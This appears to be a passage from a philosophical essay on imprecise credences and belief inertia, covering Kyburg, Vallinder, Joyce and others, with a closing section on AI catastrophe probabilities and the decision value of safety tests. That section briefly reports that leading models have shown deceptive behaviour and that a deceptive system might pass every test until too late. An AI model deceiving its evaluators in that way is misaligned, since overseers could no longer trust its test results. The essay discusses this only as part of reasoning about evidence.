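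The different rules can also lead to the same decision. If A could exchange fates with C after the guard names B, he should do so under any of the three rules, since A's best chance under generalised conditioning is no better than C's worst.

Gong and Meng trace the disagreement to what the agent thinks she has learned. In one example, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If he only saw both events and noticed that they matched, his report gives no reason to think the fight was even. If he means that the coin somehow decided the fight, the boxer's chance of winning was 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 in both cases, so it suits only the second.

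Smith's treatment of a similar example seems to me to go wrong here.

Someone who knows whether a proposition is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other. They put the true one on the heads side and hide which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with the proposition showing. Smith's agent knew nothing about the proposition beforehand, and Dempster's rule now gives it exactly 0.5. Smith defends this by comparing the coin to a report that has a 50 per cent chance of being true. But the coin was equally likely to show the proposition whether or not it was true, so the result is no evidence either way. The agent would also have moved to 0.5 if the negation had been showing. If she can foresee this before the toss, it is hard to see why she should wait for the toss before moving to 0.5.

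### Kyburg's probabilities

Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability uses neither priors nor masses. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* recommends it to people who want their beliefs to reflect only their evidence. For Kyburg, a probability is a logical relation between a body of evidence and a statement. Anyone who understands both can in principle work it out, just as they can work out whether one statement implies another. The probability comes from known frequencies, and it is usually an interval because the agent usually knows a frequency only within limits.

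The agent uses a mathematical fact about samples to get from 500 heads in 1,000 tosses to a probability. Whatever a coin's long-run frequency of heads, at least about 95 per cent of runs of 1,000 tosses have a proportion of heads within 0.031 of it. She knows nothing that marks out her run as unusual, so the probability that its proportion of heads is within 0.031 of the long-run frequency is at least about 0.95. If she regards that as high enough, she accepts that the long-run frequency is between 0.469 and 0.531 and adds this to her evidence. She also knows nothing that sets the next toss apart from the coin's other tosses, so its probability of landing heads is also 0.469 to 0.531.

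Statisticians call the interval in the middle of this argument a confidence interval. The table gives the results for three acceptance levels, calculated with the standard exact method.

| Record | 90 per cent | 95 per cent | 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.05 to 1 | 0.025 to 1 | 0.005 to 1 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.222 to 0.778 | 0.187 to 0.813 | 0.128 to 0.872 |
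| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.474 to 0.526 | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.459 to 0.541 |

The agent begins with the full range and learns gradually, which she could not do by applying generalised conditioning to the set of all beta priors. Her intervals also distinguish 5 heads in 10 tosses from 500 in 1,000. Misreadings do little harm: if a camera with an error rate of 1 per cent reported the 500 heads, she can correct the 95 per cent interval for the errors and get 0.468 to 0.532. She has no extreme priors that would keep the interval wide.

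The acceptance level plays much the same role as α in the α-cut. With α = 0.15, an agent who starts with all the beta priors also ends up with a range of about 0.469 to 0.531. Both methods discard possible frequencies that fit the record badly, and both need a standard for how poor the fit must be. Kyburg linked the acceptance level to the stakes, since someone offered odds of a thousand to one should not treat a claim as settled if it has a 5 per cent chance of being false.

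Acceptance can make learning abrupt. If Rinard's urn is one-tenth green, the probability of drawing two green marbles in a row is 0.01. An agent who accepts hypotheses at the 95 per cent level will accept that the urn is all green after two green marbles, and one who requires 99.9 per cent will do so after three. She can withdraw this conclusion if a white marble appears, but until then she treats it as settled. She will also accept some falsehoods. If she tests a hundred coins and accepts a 95 per cent interval for each, she should expect up to about five of the intervals to be wrong. Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox to make this point, concluded that a person may accept each of many statements without accepting that they are all true.

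### Which tosses to count

Every toss belongs to many classes. The next one may be a toss of this coin, a Tuesday toss and a left-handed toss, and the frequency of heads may differ between these classes. Under Kyburg's rules, roughly, the agent should use the more specific class if the intervals conflict, and the narrower interval if one lies inside the other. Suppose that ten of the thousand tosses were on Tuesdays and seven of those landed heads. The 95 per cent interval for Tuesdays is 0.348 to 0.933, which contains the interval for all the tosses, so she can ignore the day. But if 100 of the tosses were left-handed and 80 of those landed heads, the interval for left-handed tosses is 0.708 to 0.873. This conflicts with the overall interval, so she should use it when the next toss is left-handed.

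This makes the theory more flexible than Walley's model. If the thousand tosses alternated, starting with heads, then all 499 tosses that followed a tail landed heads. An agent who treats "tosses that follow a tail" as the relevant class gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.993 to 1, while Walley's model gives about 1/2.

The same flexibility makes it harder to do without prior assumptions. In any long record, someone who looks at enough classes of tosses, such as those whose numbers in the sequence share some unusual arithmetical property, will find one with a striking frequency by chance. The agent needs to know which classes to take seriously before she looks at the results. This assumption resembles the judgement that the tosses are exchangeable, which also settles in advance which differences between them matter.

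The claim that she "knows nothing" unusual about her sample involves another, unstated commitment. A person with the prior Beta(5990, 4010) would regard 500 heads in 1,000 tosses as a fluke and would not give the 95 per cent interval a probability of 0.95. Kyburg would reply that she is not entitled to such a prior unless she knows some frequencies that support it. That reply would exclude stubborn priors by a rule about what counts as a reason. Whether this is better than directly limiting the strength of priors depends on whether the rule has independent support. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* maintains that it does, but also advises convinced followers of Kyburg not to discard credal sets entirely.

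### Calibration in the betting games

Calibration, which Peden and colleagues prefer to the α-cut, is an approach of this kind. Since the theories they discuss all do about equally well in the long run, they emphasize how players perform in the coin-betting game when samples are small.

Peden and colleagues report that Stan, the player with the uniform prior, has so far done at least as well on that test as every Calibration player, and better than players using Dempster–Shafer methods. These results concern particular players betting on exchangeable tosses, a problem that suits a uniform prior well.

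A player who uses confidence intervals can bet differently depending on the acceptance level. In the earlier example, she had seen 8 heads in 9 tosses and could buy a ticket on heads for 0.7 or one on tails for 0.3. At the 95 per cent level, her interval for heads is 0.518 to 0.997. Under the Optimist rule, which gives three quarters of the weight to a ticket's highest expected payoff, the heads ticket is worth 0.88 and the tails ticket 0.36. The heads ticket exceeds its price by more, so she bets on heads, as Stan does. At the 99.9 per cent level, her interval is 0.306 to 0.9999 and the tickets are worth 0.83 and 0.52. The tails ticket now exceeds its price by more, so she bets on tails.

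## Whether evidence alone can justify a way out

Someone who starts with a credence of 0 to 1 and still wants to learn has to choose a prior strength in Walley's model, a value of α for the α-cut, or an acceptance level in Kyburg's theory. Each choice affects how she will respond to evidence, so it is hard to see how evidence could determine the choice. This is a problem for a strict evidentialist, who thinks that only evidence should affect her beliefs, though many statisticians wouldn't mind, since they often choose priors for convenience.

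Vallinder argues that strict evidentialists cannot avoid belief inertia, and that the problem extends far beyond beliefs about coins. He calls the inertia in the coin example local because it affects only beliefs about the tosses. Under global belief inertia, an agent's credence in every proposition runs from 0 to 1 unless her evidence entails the proposition or its negation. Vallinder thinks Joyce's evidentialism implies that rational people have global belief inertia. He denies that they do, and considers this implication a decisive reason to abandon Joyce's view.

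### An agent with no evidence

The argument starts from what Vallinder calls the evidence grounding thesis, which requires an agent's credal set to contain all and only the probability functions compatible with her total evidence. He assumes that compatibility is objective, so an agent with no evidence must start with one particular set, the set of all functions compatible with having no evidence.

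Several familiar principles exclude some functions even in her case. The principal principle requires credences to match known chances, and similar principles require deference to experts. Another principle ties chances to physical symmetries, such as a coin's even density. But these principles only say what a member should believe on the supposition that something else is true. A member that obeys the principal principle gives rain a credence of 0.3 on the supposition that the chance of rain is 0.3. The principle doesn't limit how likely the member may think that chance is. The member's credence in rain is

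p(rain) = ∫ x · f(x) dx,

which is the average of the possible chances x, weighted by f, the way the member spreads its probability over them. Without evidence, the agent has no grounds for excluding any f, so her credence in rain covers the whole range, as it did for heads with the coin of unknown bias. The regularity principle, which reserves a credence of 0 for impossible propositions, would remove only the endpoints. Vallinder concludes that her prior credence in every contingent proposition (one that could be true or false) runs from 0 to 1.

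This conclusion is slightly too strong. Take the proposition that it will rain and the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4. Even a member that is certain about the chance can't give this proposition a credence above 0.4 without violating the principal principle. The conclusion therefore needs an exception for some propositions about chances. Ordinary propositions about rain, ravens or coin tosses are unaffected.

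### Why the range stays full

Starting with the full range from 0 to 1 does not guarantee inertia, since an agent with Walley's model starts with that range for heads and learns quickly. Vallinder completes the argument by considering the ways an agent could narrow her credence, such as learning a chance, and arguing that she can hardly ever use them. There is also a more direct proof.

Let E be the evidence that 500 of 1,000 tosses landed heads, and let P be the proposition that the next toss will land heads. "E and P" is a contingent proposition, so some member gives it a probability of at least 0.99. After conditioning on E, that member gives P a probability of

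p(E and P) / p(E),

which is also at least 0.99, because p(E) can't exceed 1. "E and not P" is contingent too, so another member gives that at least 0.99, and after conditioning it gives P at most 0.01. The same reasoning works for numbers as close to 1 as one likes, so the agent's credence in P still runs from 0 to 1. It also works for almost any other evidence that leaves P open. It fails if E is a claim about the chance of P, because the principal principle then prevents "E and P" from having a probability close to 1.

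Walley's agent avoids belief inertia because she is ignorant only about single outcomes, and has opinions about combinations of tosses before she sees any. According to the evidence grounding thesis, an agent with no evidence is not entitled to those opinions.

The probability functions in the proof are bizarre, since before any toss they assign a probability close to 1 to exactly 500 of the tosses landing heads. But being bizarre is not evidence against them. Hume's problem of induction has the same source. Any record of the past is logically compatible with more than one future, so inferring the future from it requires something besides the record.

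An agent in this condition can only be certain that a proposition is true, be certain that it is false, or have credences spread over the whole range. Vallinder notes that the agent can still make some comparisons, such as judging four heads in a row more likely than five. But she can't be more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than that it will snow in Cairo next July.

### Can the evidentialist reject a premise?

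Vallinder defends applying the evidence grounding thesis to beliefs based on no evidence, even though nobody has ever held such beliefs. He uses the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's idea that a prior represents someone's ultimate standards for judging evidence. An agent who always updates by conditioning behaves as if she had started from some prior, so demands on her present beliefs are also demands on that prior. For example, Joyce thinks it irrational to give an exact credence to drawing a black marble from an urn when one knows nothing about the colours inside. Joyce must therefore reject any prior whose members would all assign the same exact credence to that draw after conditioning on the information about the urn.

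This reply is sound for an agent who updates by conditioning alone. An agent who also discards members that predicted badly, as under the α-cut, has no fixed prior of this kind. Vallinder considers a simple threshold rule for discarding members and objects that it goes beyond the evidence. He is partly right. The tosses determine which members predicted best, but they don't support any particular value of α, so the agent has to choose how poor a prediction to tolerate. In any case, the α-cut would not remove the members in the proof, because they predicted the evidence almost perfectly.

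It is easier to question whether compatibility is objective. Joyce describes the members of a credal set as functions that the agent *takes* to be compatible with her evidence, which leaves open whether compatibility is up to her. If it is, she can leave out any stubborn priors she dislikes. But someone else with the same evidence could keep them, and neither could claim that the evidence required her credal set.

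Vallinder also thinks the objective version is hard to believe without a strict rule that ties credences to chances. Present evidence clearly does not support an exact credence that Paris will have four millimetres of precipitation on 3 April 2237. It doesn't follow that the evidence supports one exact interval, which seems just as doubtful. If the evidence instead supports several intervals equally well, it is unclear why it should not also support some exact credences. Whatever makes a credence of 0.02 seem unjustified also makes an interval from 0.0199 to 0.0201 seem unjustified. The evidentialist must therefore be objecting to credences that are *too* precise for the evidence, and she needs an account of when a credence is too precise.

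The premise about symmetries depends on what counts as evidence. An agent can't infer a coin's chance of heads from its symmetry without some physics, and her credence in any physical theory runs from 0 to 1. Vallinder says she can't learn a theory as evidence, because theories go beyond what she has observed. Timothy Williamson defines evidence more broadly, as everything a person knows. On his view, someone who knows enough mechanics could condition on it, and every credence function in her set would then put the chance of heads close to 1/2.

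However, she must have learned mechanics somehow. If she did so by updating a credal set on observations, the proof applies to the theory just as it applies to the next toss. A broader definition of evidence therefore helps only if she can gain knowledge in some way other than conditioning. Kyburg's agent does so by accepting claims about frequencies once they are probable enough.

### The evidentialist's dilemma

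Vallinder argues that evidentialists can avoid global inertia only by putting stronger constraints on the one rational prior or by allowing several different priors to be rational. Evidentialists criticise other Bayesians for doing either.

An evidentialist could restore learning by requiring everyone to use beta priors with a strength of at most 10 for an unfamiliar coin. But she has no evidence about the coin, and so no evidence against a prior of strength 11. Joyce complained that the principle of indifference makes people act on information they do not have, and this requirement has the same fault. If she instead lets people choose the strength, two people who choose differently will have different beliefs despite having the same evidence, which is what evidentialists dislike about subjective Bayesianism.

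Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, similarly argues that credal sets in general face the same worries about arbitrariness that were supposed to motivate them.

In *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, Castro and Hart (2019) direct a version of this argument at impermissivists, who hold that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to any proposition. Permissivists deny this, often citing cases in which well-informed people seem to disagree reasonably, such as two jurors who heard the same testimony but have credences of 0.4 and 0.7 in the defendant's guilt.

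*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists three replies that impermissivists can make. They can say that the jurors' evidence differs, that one juror has made a mistake, or that the evidence supports a single imprecise attitude that includes both opinions. On the third view, both jurors are too precise, and each should have a credence of, say, 0.4 to 0.7.

Castro and Hart argue that this last reply does not work. The impermissivist has to say which opinions belong in the range. As Bradley reports their argument, she should not allow arbitrary credences, so she must include every exact credence consistent with the evidence and the principles of rationality. For a coin of unknown bias, the range must then include every beta prior, however slowly it responds to evidence, and this leads to inertia. She could keep only the opinions that sensible people hold, but would then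 have to explain why the range ends at 0.7 and not at 0.72. The argument does not affect an impermissivist who rejects strict evidentialism and also tolerates arbitrary credences, but she would have little reason to recommend the imprecise attitude.

### Epistemic risk as a principle of rationality

Bradley answers Castro and Hart by requiring that a run of heads should raise the lower probability of another head above some minimum, which limits s. He counts this requirement as a principle of rationality, and he says the minimum is not arbitrary, because it reflects the agent's attitude to epistemic risk.

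Christopher Meacham distinguishes two claims that matter for judging this reply. Agent Uniqueness allows each agent only one rational state given her evidence. Permission Parity requires the same states to be permissible for everyone. Bradley's view is compatible with Agent Uniqueness, since an agent's attitude to risk might settle her s. But it violates Permission Parity because it implies that a cautious person and a bold one with the same evidence should have different credences.

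Bradley's account keeps less of impermissivism than it may seem to. Many self-described permissivists already agree that each person has only one rational response to her evidence. They deny only that this response is the same for everyone, so they could accept the whole account. It helps someone who wants credal sets to allow learning, but it doesn't make evidence alone settle what everybody should believe.

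His second reply to those who insist on Permission Parity is that even an agent who includes every beta prior has some opinions about the coin, because none of those priors gives more than 1/2 to one head and one tail in the next two tosses. That is true, but tossing the coin never narrows her interval for that outcome, which is still 0 to 1/2 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. She can't learn that the outcome's probability is close to 1/2, even though a fair coin would be the obvious explanation of the record.

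### Joyce accepts the result

Joyce accepts inertia for the unfamiliar coin because he thinks people can't learn from data without prior views about what the data would show. Vallinder finds this quite plausible for such a contrived example. Someone who knows so little might not know which hypotheses the tosses would support.

Inertia is much harder to accept if it is global. If learning always requires prior views about what data would show, nobody could have acquired all of those views by learning from data. Either people are entitled to some of them without evidence, or nobody has ever rationally learned anything by induction. Joyce's evidentialism seems to rule out the first option. He could say that his notion of compatibility was always less permissive than the one in Vallinder's argument, but he would then have to explain what excludes the extra credence functions when there is no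 evidence.

Bradley defends inertia in a narrower range of cases. He compares the vacuous prior to a committee that includes inductive sceptics, which will naturally struggle to learn. But he thinks people are almost never that ignorant, and that even when they are, they can make some "defeasible structural assumptions", such as that the tosses are exchangeable.

This describes quite well how people reason, but it does not help the strict evidentialist. Her knowledge that she is watching repeated tosses of one coin is evidence, but her assumption that the order of the tosses doesn't matter is not, even if she is prepared to withdraw it later.

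### Whether ignorance imposes constraints

Rinard rejects the slogan "no evidence, no constraints", which underlies much of the evidentialist argument. Its defenders ask what grounds an agent could have for restricting her credal set if she has no evidence about a proposition. According to Rinard, having no evidence is itself a reason to be far from certain. That excludes some members of the set, such as those that assign a credence near 1 to drawing green from MYSTERY.

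This means that having no evidence no longer requires including every function. But requiring uncertainty about the next outcome is not enough, because Vallinder's theorem showed that a prior can give heads a moderate credence and still change far too little in response to evidence. The natural extension is to also exclude priors that concentrate almost all their probability near one value of the coin's bias, such as Beta(5990, 4010).

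But the rule can't apply to every proposition. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, every member must give most of the tickets a very low probability of winning. If we divide the possible chances of heads into a million bands, every member must give some band a probability of at most one in a million. The agent therefore has to decide which propositions the rule covers. The principle of indifference faced much the same difficulty, because applying it required a correct list of colours. A rule about a hundred bands of chances may still be reasonable, but the absence of evidence doesn't justify choosing a hundred.

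### Openness to revision

Vallinder looks for a more basic requirement that explains why inert credences are irrational. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) thinks this is unnecessary because being open to revision is a basic requirement in its own right. Philosophers already accept this requirement for people with exact credences. David Lewis and others defended regularity by saying that someone who gives a possible proposition a credence of 0 could never come to believe it, whatever the evidence. Moss thinks an agent whose credal set can't change in response to evidence is also closed-minded, and just as irrational for the same reasons.

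Her requirement applies to the credal set as a whole. She calls a constraint pointwise if a set satisfies it exactly when every member of the set belongs to a fixed collection of acceptable members, and global otherwise. To illustrate, a group of people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, and a marching band can spread out to fill a football field, which no single musician could do.

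Bradley objects that a maximum strength constrains each member separately. This is true of a fixed maximum, such as "no member has a strength above 10", but the rule "there is some limit on the members' strength" is global by Moss's definition. If it were pointwise, every beta prior would be acceptable, because a set with just one beta prior always has a limit. The set of all beta priors would then satisfy the rule, but there is no limit on the strength of its members.

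The general case for openness supports only the rule that there should be some limit. The agent can't use it to decide whether the limit should be 10 or a trillion. Once she picks a number, she has the pointwise rule Bradley describes and his problem of justifying the number.

Openness is also difficult to define in a way that rules out inertia. Moss cites Weatherson's requirement that for any proposition, some evidence would make the agent confident in it. The agent in Rinard's urn case meets this requirement even though no number of green draws narrows her credence, because she could become certain of "all green" by emptying the urn and looking. A suitable rule would have to require her to learn from samples and specify how large a sample should be enough, but the evidence was supposed to settle both of these details.

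Moss aims to show that defenders of imprecise credences have more replies available than people had assumed, and she succeeds. She does not claim to prove that imprecise credences are ever required or even permissible. A defender who wants evidence to determine a unique credal set needs more than openness.

### Four evidentialist standards

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* divides strict evidentialism into four standards, which makes the replies easier to compare. Proportionality requires the strength of a belief to match the evidence. Uniqueness requires people with the same evidence to have the same kind of belief. Under Representation, beliefs based on two bodies of evidence should reflect any difference in how well that evidence supports a proposition. Under Exclusion, a belief is defective if it is affected by anything other than evidence, such as wishful thinking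 or aesthetic taste.

An agent who accepts global inertia can satisfy Uniqueness and Exclusion, but she violates Proportionality, since her credence in "all green" is just as wide after four billion green marbles as before. For the same reason, she does badly on Representation.

The paper argues that Rinard's narrower interval violates two of the standards. Suppose an ignorant agent's credence in heads runs from δ to 1 − δ, where δ is tiny. Her evidence doesn't determine δ, so two people with the same evidence can choose different values, and Uniqueness fails. The paper also says she must give a very low credence to a long run of heads even though she has no evidence against it, which would violate Proportionality.

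That second objection holds if every member treats the tosses as independent. A member that gives each toss a 0.99999 probability of heads then gives a million heads in a row only about 0.00005. But members that don't treat the tosses as independent can give a probability of 0.9 to the coin always landing heads, and so at least 0.9 to a million heads in a row. A better version of the objection does not depend on independence. A sequence of 17 tosses has 131,072 possible outcomes. If every member gave each outcome a probability of at least 0.00001, its probabilities would add up to more than 1.3, which is impossible. So she can't apply the same minimum to every proposition she is ignorant about.

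These objections have force only for a strict evidentialist, as the paper acknowledges, and Rinard is not one. Bradley's reply also fails the paper's standards. If attitudes to risk lead two people with the same evidence to different values of s, something besides evidence affects their beliefs, which violates Exclusion, and they disagree, which violates Uniqueness.

The paper recommends Kyburg's theory because its rules determine a unique probability from an agent's total evidence, without priors. This is right once the total evidence is fixed, but the agent's acceptance level determines which statistical claims are part of that evidence. Two people who saw the same tosses can therefore end up with different intervals if their acceptance levels differ. This is consistent with uniqueness only because people who have accepted different claims count as having different total evidence.

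*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* allows evidentialists some subjective judgement about what to count as evidence, since they must weigh the wish for true evidence against the risk of accepting false evidence. But it adds that evidentialism loses much of its purpose if total evidence is subjective. To justify the theory completely, an evidentialist would therefore also need objective grounds for the acceptance level.

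Kyburg also needs to restrict which frequencies count. Roger White pointed out that if someone knows that exactly one of ten statements is true, she knows that the frequency of truth among them is 1/10. If her credences had to match known frequencies, she would have to give each statement a credence of 1/10, just as the principle of indifference requires. Kyburg blocks this by not allowing words like "true" to define the classes used to work out probabilities. According to the paper, an existing opposition to the principle of indifference justifies this restriction, which may be a good reason but is not evidence about any of the ten statements.

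### Precise Bayesians have to choose too

A person with a single prior must also avoid stubborn priors before she has evidence against them, but she need not claim that her choice was based on evidence. In *Ignorance prior*, Yudkowsky writes that people usually want a prior for ignorance to be simple to describe and to help them learn well from evidence. These aims are sensible, but they are not facts about the coin.

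Some precise Bayesians do look for a unique prior, and they mostly use symmetry. Bradley explains how far this gets them. If the order of the tosses doesn't matter and heads and tails are interchangeable, then a few further conditions of the same kind lead to Carnap's family of priors, which sets no limit on strength. Requiring the prior to stay the same under every transformation that preserves the structure of the possibilities does fix its strength, but at 0. An agent with that prior is certain, before any toss, that the coin will always land the same way. Symmetry therefore either leaves the strength open or chooses an absurd value. (Patrick Maher argues for a strength of 2 on other grounds.)

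A precise Bayesian could say that there are facts about which priors are rational, and that stubborn ones aren't. Vallinder discusses a defender of credal sets who says the same about sets. He makes two points against this position, without trying to refute it. First, people who share Joyce's motives are unlikely to accept it, because Joyce criticised objective precise Bayesians for choosing priors in much this way. Second, its defenders should at least show that none of the credal sets they call rational leads to widespread inertia before anyone can say that the problem is solved.

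Some sets of priors avoid belief inertia. For a coin, one such set contains the uniform prior and every other prior whose density at any chance of heads is at most 100 times its density at any other. The agent's credence in heads initially ranges from 0.091 to 0.909, and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it ranges from about 0.473 to 0.527. The same method works for all propositions at once. The set then contains a central prior over all propositions and every probability function whose odds between any two complete descriptions of the world are within a factor of 100 of the central prior's odds. Conditioning preserves this factor, so if evidence raises the central prior's odds on a hypothesis to a million to one, every member's odds are at least ten thousand to one.

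So the agent can avoid global inertia, but she needs a good precise prior to put at the centre. Like a precise Bayesian, she has the problem of choosing that prior, and she must also choose the factor of 100. Her conclusions then hold for many priors, not only her favourite. That may be worth having, but neither choice came from evidence.

Carr thinks that defenders of credal sets should go further. In her view, the imprecise model faces worries about arbitrariness because it contains an idealisation, and removing the idealisation effectively turns it into a kind of precise model. An agent with poor evidence would then be uncertain about what she ought to believe. Her exact credences would reflect that uncertainty, so she would not need a full range of credences to express it.

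One of Vallinder's suggestions is to make imprecision optional. Every function in the credal set would have to meet the constraints of rationality, but the set would not have to include every function that meets them. People could then decide how firm their conclusions should be when evidence is limited, which he calls partly a matter of epistemic taste. He says any view that avoids inertia has to go beyond the evidence, and that precise Bayesianism goes wrong by forcing people to go *far* beyond it.

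This means giving up the claim that poor evidence requires imprecise credences. A set whose only member is an acceptable function also contains only acceptable functions, so the precise Bayesian's state is permissible unless another rule excludes it. Vallinder accepts that this greatly reduces the advantage of credal sets over subjective precise Bayesianism.

An imprecise prior keeps some of its advantage over a precise one. One agent might use the uniform prior for a coin and another Walley's model with s = 2. The uniform prior belongs to Walley's set, so whatever is true of every prior in the set is true of the uniform prior, but not vice versa. The agent with the set therefore commits herself to less. But both agents learn quickly only because they assumed a prior strength of 2, for which neither had any evidence.

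## Refusing to give probabilities for AI outcomes

People who decline to say how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can mean different things. Some may have no opinion at all, so their credence runs from 0 to 1. Others have a rough opinion, such as "between 1 and 50 per cent", and object to narrowing it further. Some may have a number in mind but keep it private because they expect others to misuse it. Others may think governments should not act on such numbers, whatever anyone privately believes. Belief inertia is a problem only for people with no opinion at all, and hardly anyone who publicly refuses to give a probability seems to be one of them.

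The best-known refusal is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, such as the probability that it will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events or a reliable model, and otherwise has only personal judgement. Extinction from AI has no similar past events and no reliable model, and personal judgements of its probability vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, three quarters of the superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1 per cent or less, while a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more.

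Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities to justify state restrictions on people's freedom. They don't mind academics forecasting existential risk, and they think the forecasts may help companies, but they hold that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept that principle and still have an exact credence. They also say that people interpret the numbers so differently that there is reason to keep them private. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by counting herself a techno-optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15 per cent.

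They also have opinions about AI risk that nobody with a credence of 0 to 1 could have. They think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They want governments to fund that research and be ready to change course. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says their framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems improving themselves. He clearly expects that evidence could change his mind.

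Both also take part in forecasting. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about a project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Kapoor co-wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which predicts that AI will master existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

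A different sort of refusal is common on internet forums about improving the long-run future. Some writers there think the evidence is too complicated to justify a single probability that, for example, a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. They might instead give a range of 0.45 to 0.65. They usually don't start from the full range of 0 to 1, because they think principles such as a preference for simpler hypotheses already exclude some priors.

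This range leaves the question open, but it is not inert. Evidence 1.25 times as likely if a pause helps as if it doesn't would raise the lower end to 0.506, and evidence twice as likely if a pause doesn't help would bring the upper end down to 0.48. Weaker evidence moves both ends without settling whether a pause is more likely to help than not. The writers' critics reply that priors exist to represent uncertainty when there is little evidence, and they raise the familiar objection that the range's endpoints are arbitrary. The writers answer that giving a best guess under pressure doesn't make it their belief. This dispute is serious, but belief inertia can't settle it because both sides can learn from evidence.

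### Three responses to the same evidence

Suppose that people will either keep control of AI or lose it, causing a catastrophe. Researchers have a test for new models that gives a bad result with probability 0.8 if the catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. Assume also that the results are independent once we know whether the catastrophe is coming. Each bad result then multiplies the odds on catastrophe by 4, because it is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. Real evidence about AI is less tidy than this. The table compares three people's credences in catastrophe.

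| Starting credence | After 1 bad result | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.8 | 0.39 to 0.98 | 0.91 to 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The first row follows from the general proof of inertia. In the second row, one bad result increases the width of the range from 0.49 to 0.76, but it also raises both ends, and further bad results soon narrow the range.

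People who disagree strongly could both learn from such a test. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Five bad results would raise these probabilities to 0.51 and 0.997.

But this assumes that people agree about what a bad result means, and with AI they often don't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can handle. People who fear superintelligence worry that a deceptive system will pass every test until it is too late. Suppose the members of a credal set disagree in this way, so that their likelihood ratios for a bad result range from 1/2 to 8. A credence of 0.01–0.5 then widens to 0.005–0.89 after one bad result and to 0.0003–0.99997 after five,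 which is nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Limiting the priors can't prevent this, because the problem is in the likelihoods. If every member of the set agreed that a bad result at least doubles the odds, the lower end of the range would reach 0.91 after ten bad results. A similar disagreement about likelihoods may explain why the 2022 tournament changed few minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disputes to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

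### What an inert credence does to a decision

Suppose a government can require a safeguard that costs 20 units and would prevent a catastrophe costing 100. Someone with a single prior should favor the safeguard if her credence in catastrophe is above 0.2. If she starts at 0.1, she opposes it at first but changes her mind after one bad test result.

There are several decision rules for credal sets. Γ-maximin, a worst-case rule, ranks options by the lowest expected value that any probability function in the set gives them. Maximality is more permissive and rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value according to every function in the set.

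With a credence of 0 to 1, the worst-case rule always requires the safeguard, even after a million good results, because some members of the set still assign catastrophe a probability near 1. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains that worst-case optimisation can reduce to maximin, which considers only the worst outcome of each option and ignores probabilities. Under maximality, the government may either require the safeguard or not, whatever the tests show, short of proof.

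An official with a range of 0.01 to 0.5 gets the same initial advice from both rules, but in her case test results can change it. After two good results, the upper end of her range is 0.06, and under both rules she should drop the safeguard. After three bad results, the lower end is 0.39, and under both rules she should require it.

An inert credence does not necessarily make people cautious. Suppose the safeguard might itself cause a disaster with a loss of 150, perhaps by concentrating control of AI in a few hands, and the official's credence in that also runs from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, the official would now reject the safeguard. The choice depends only on which imagined disaster is larger, so anyone who can think of a worse one can reverse it.

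### Whether evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone with a single prior who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can free evidence be bad?* that looking first lets her choose the best option for each possible finding, and the average of those results can't be lower than the average result of the one option she would have chosen without looking.

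In the safeguard case, the person who starts at 0.1 expects a loss of 10 if she decides without a test. If she takes one test, she will require the safeguard only after a bad result, which has a probability of 0.26. Her expected loss is then

0.26 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 7.2,

where the second term covers a catastrophe that the test failed to detect. The test is therefore worth 2.8 units to her.

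Testing is worth nothing to an official whose credence ranges from 0 to 1 and who updates and then applies the worst-case rule. She will pay 20 for the safeguard whatever the result, so she has no reason to spend anything on a test. A single test is also worth nothing to the official whose range is 0.01 to 0.5, because one good result only lowers the top of her range to 0.2, where the safeguard just breaks even. But two tests reduce her worst-case expected loss from 20 to 15.2.

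Whether someone applies the rule before or after updating can change the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines the value of information by comparing whole plans, which the agent evaluates before the evidence arrives. Suppose the government must fund one of two defences. One is worth 1 unit under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second, and the other is the reverse. Without a test, either choice could be worth nothing. A plan to fund whichever defence a test favours has an expected value of 0.8 under both hypotheses, so the test has value even for someone whose credence in each hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1.

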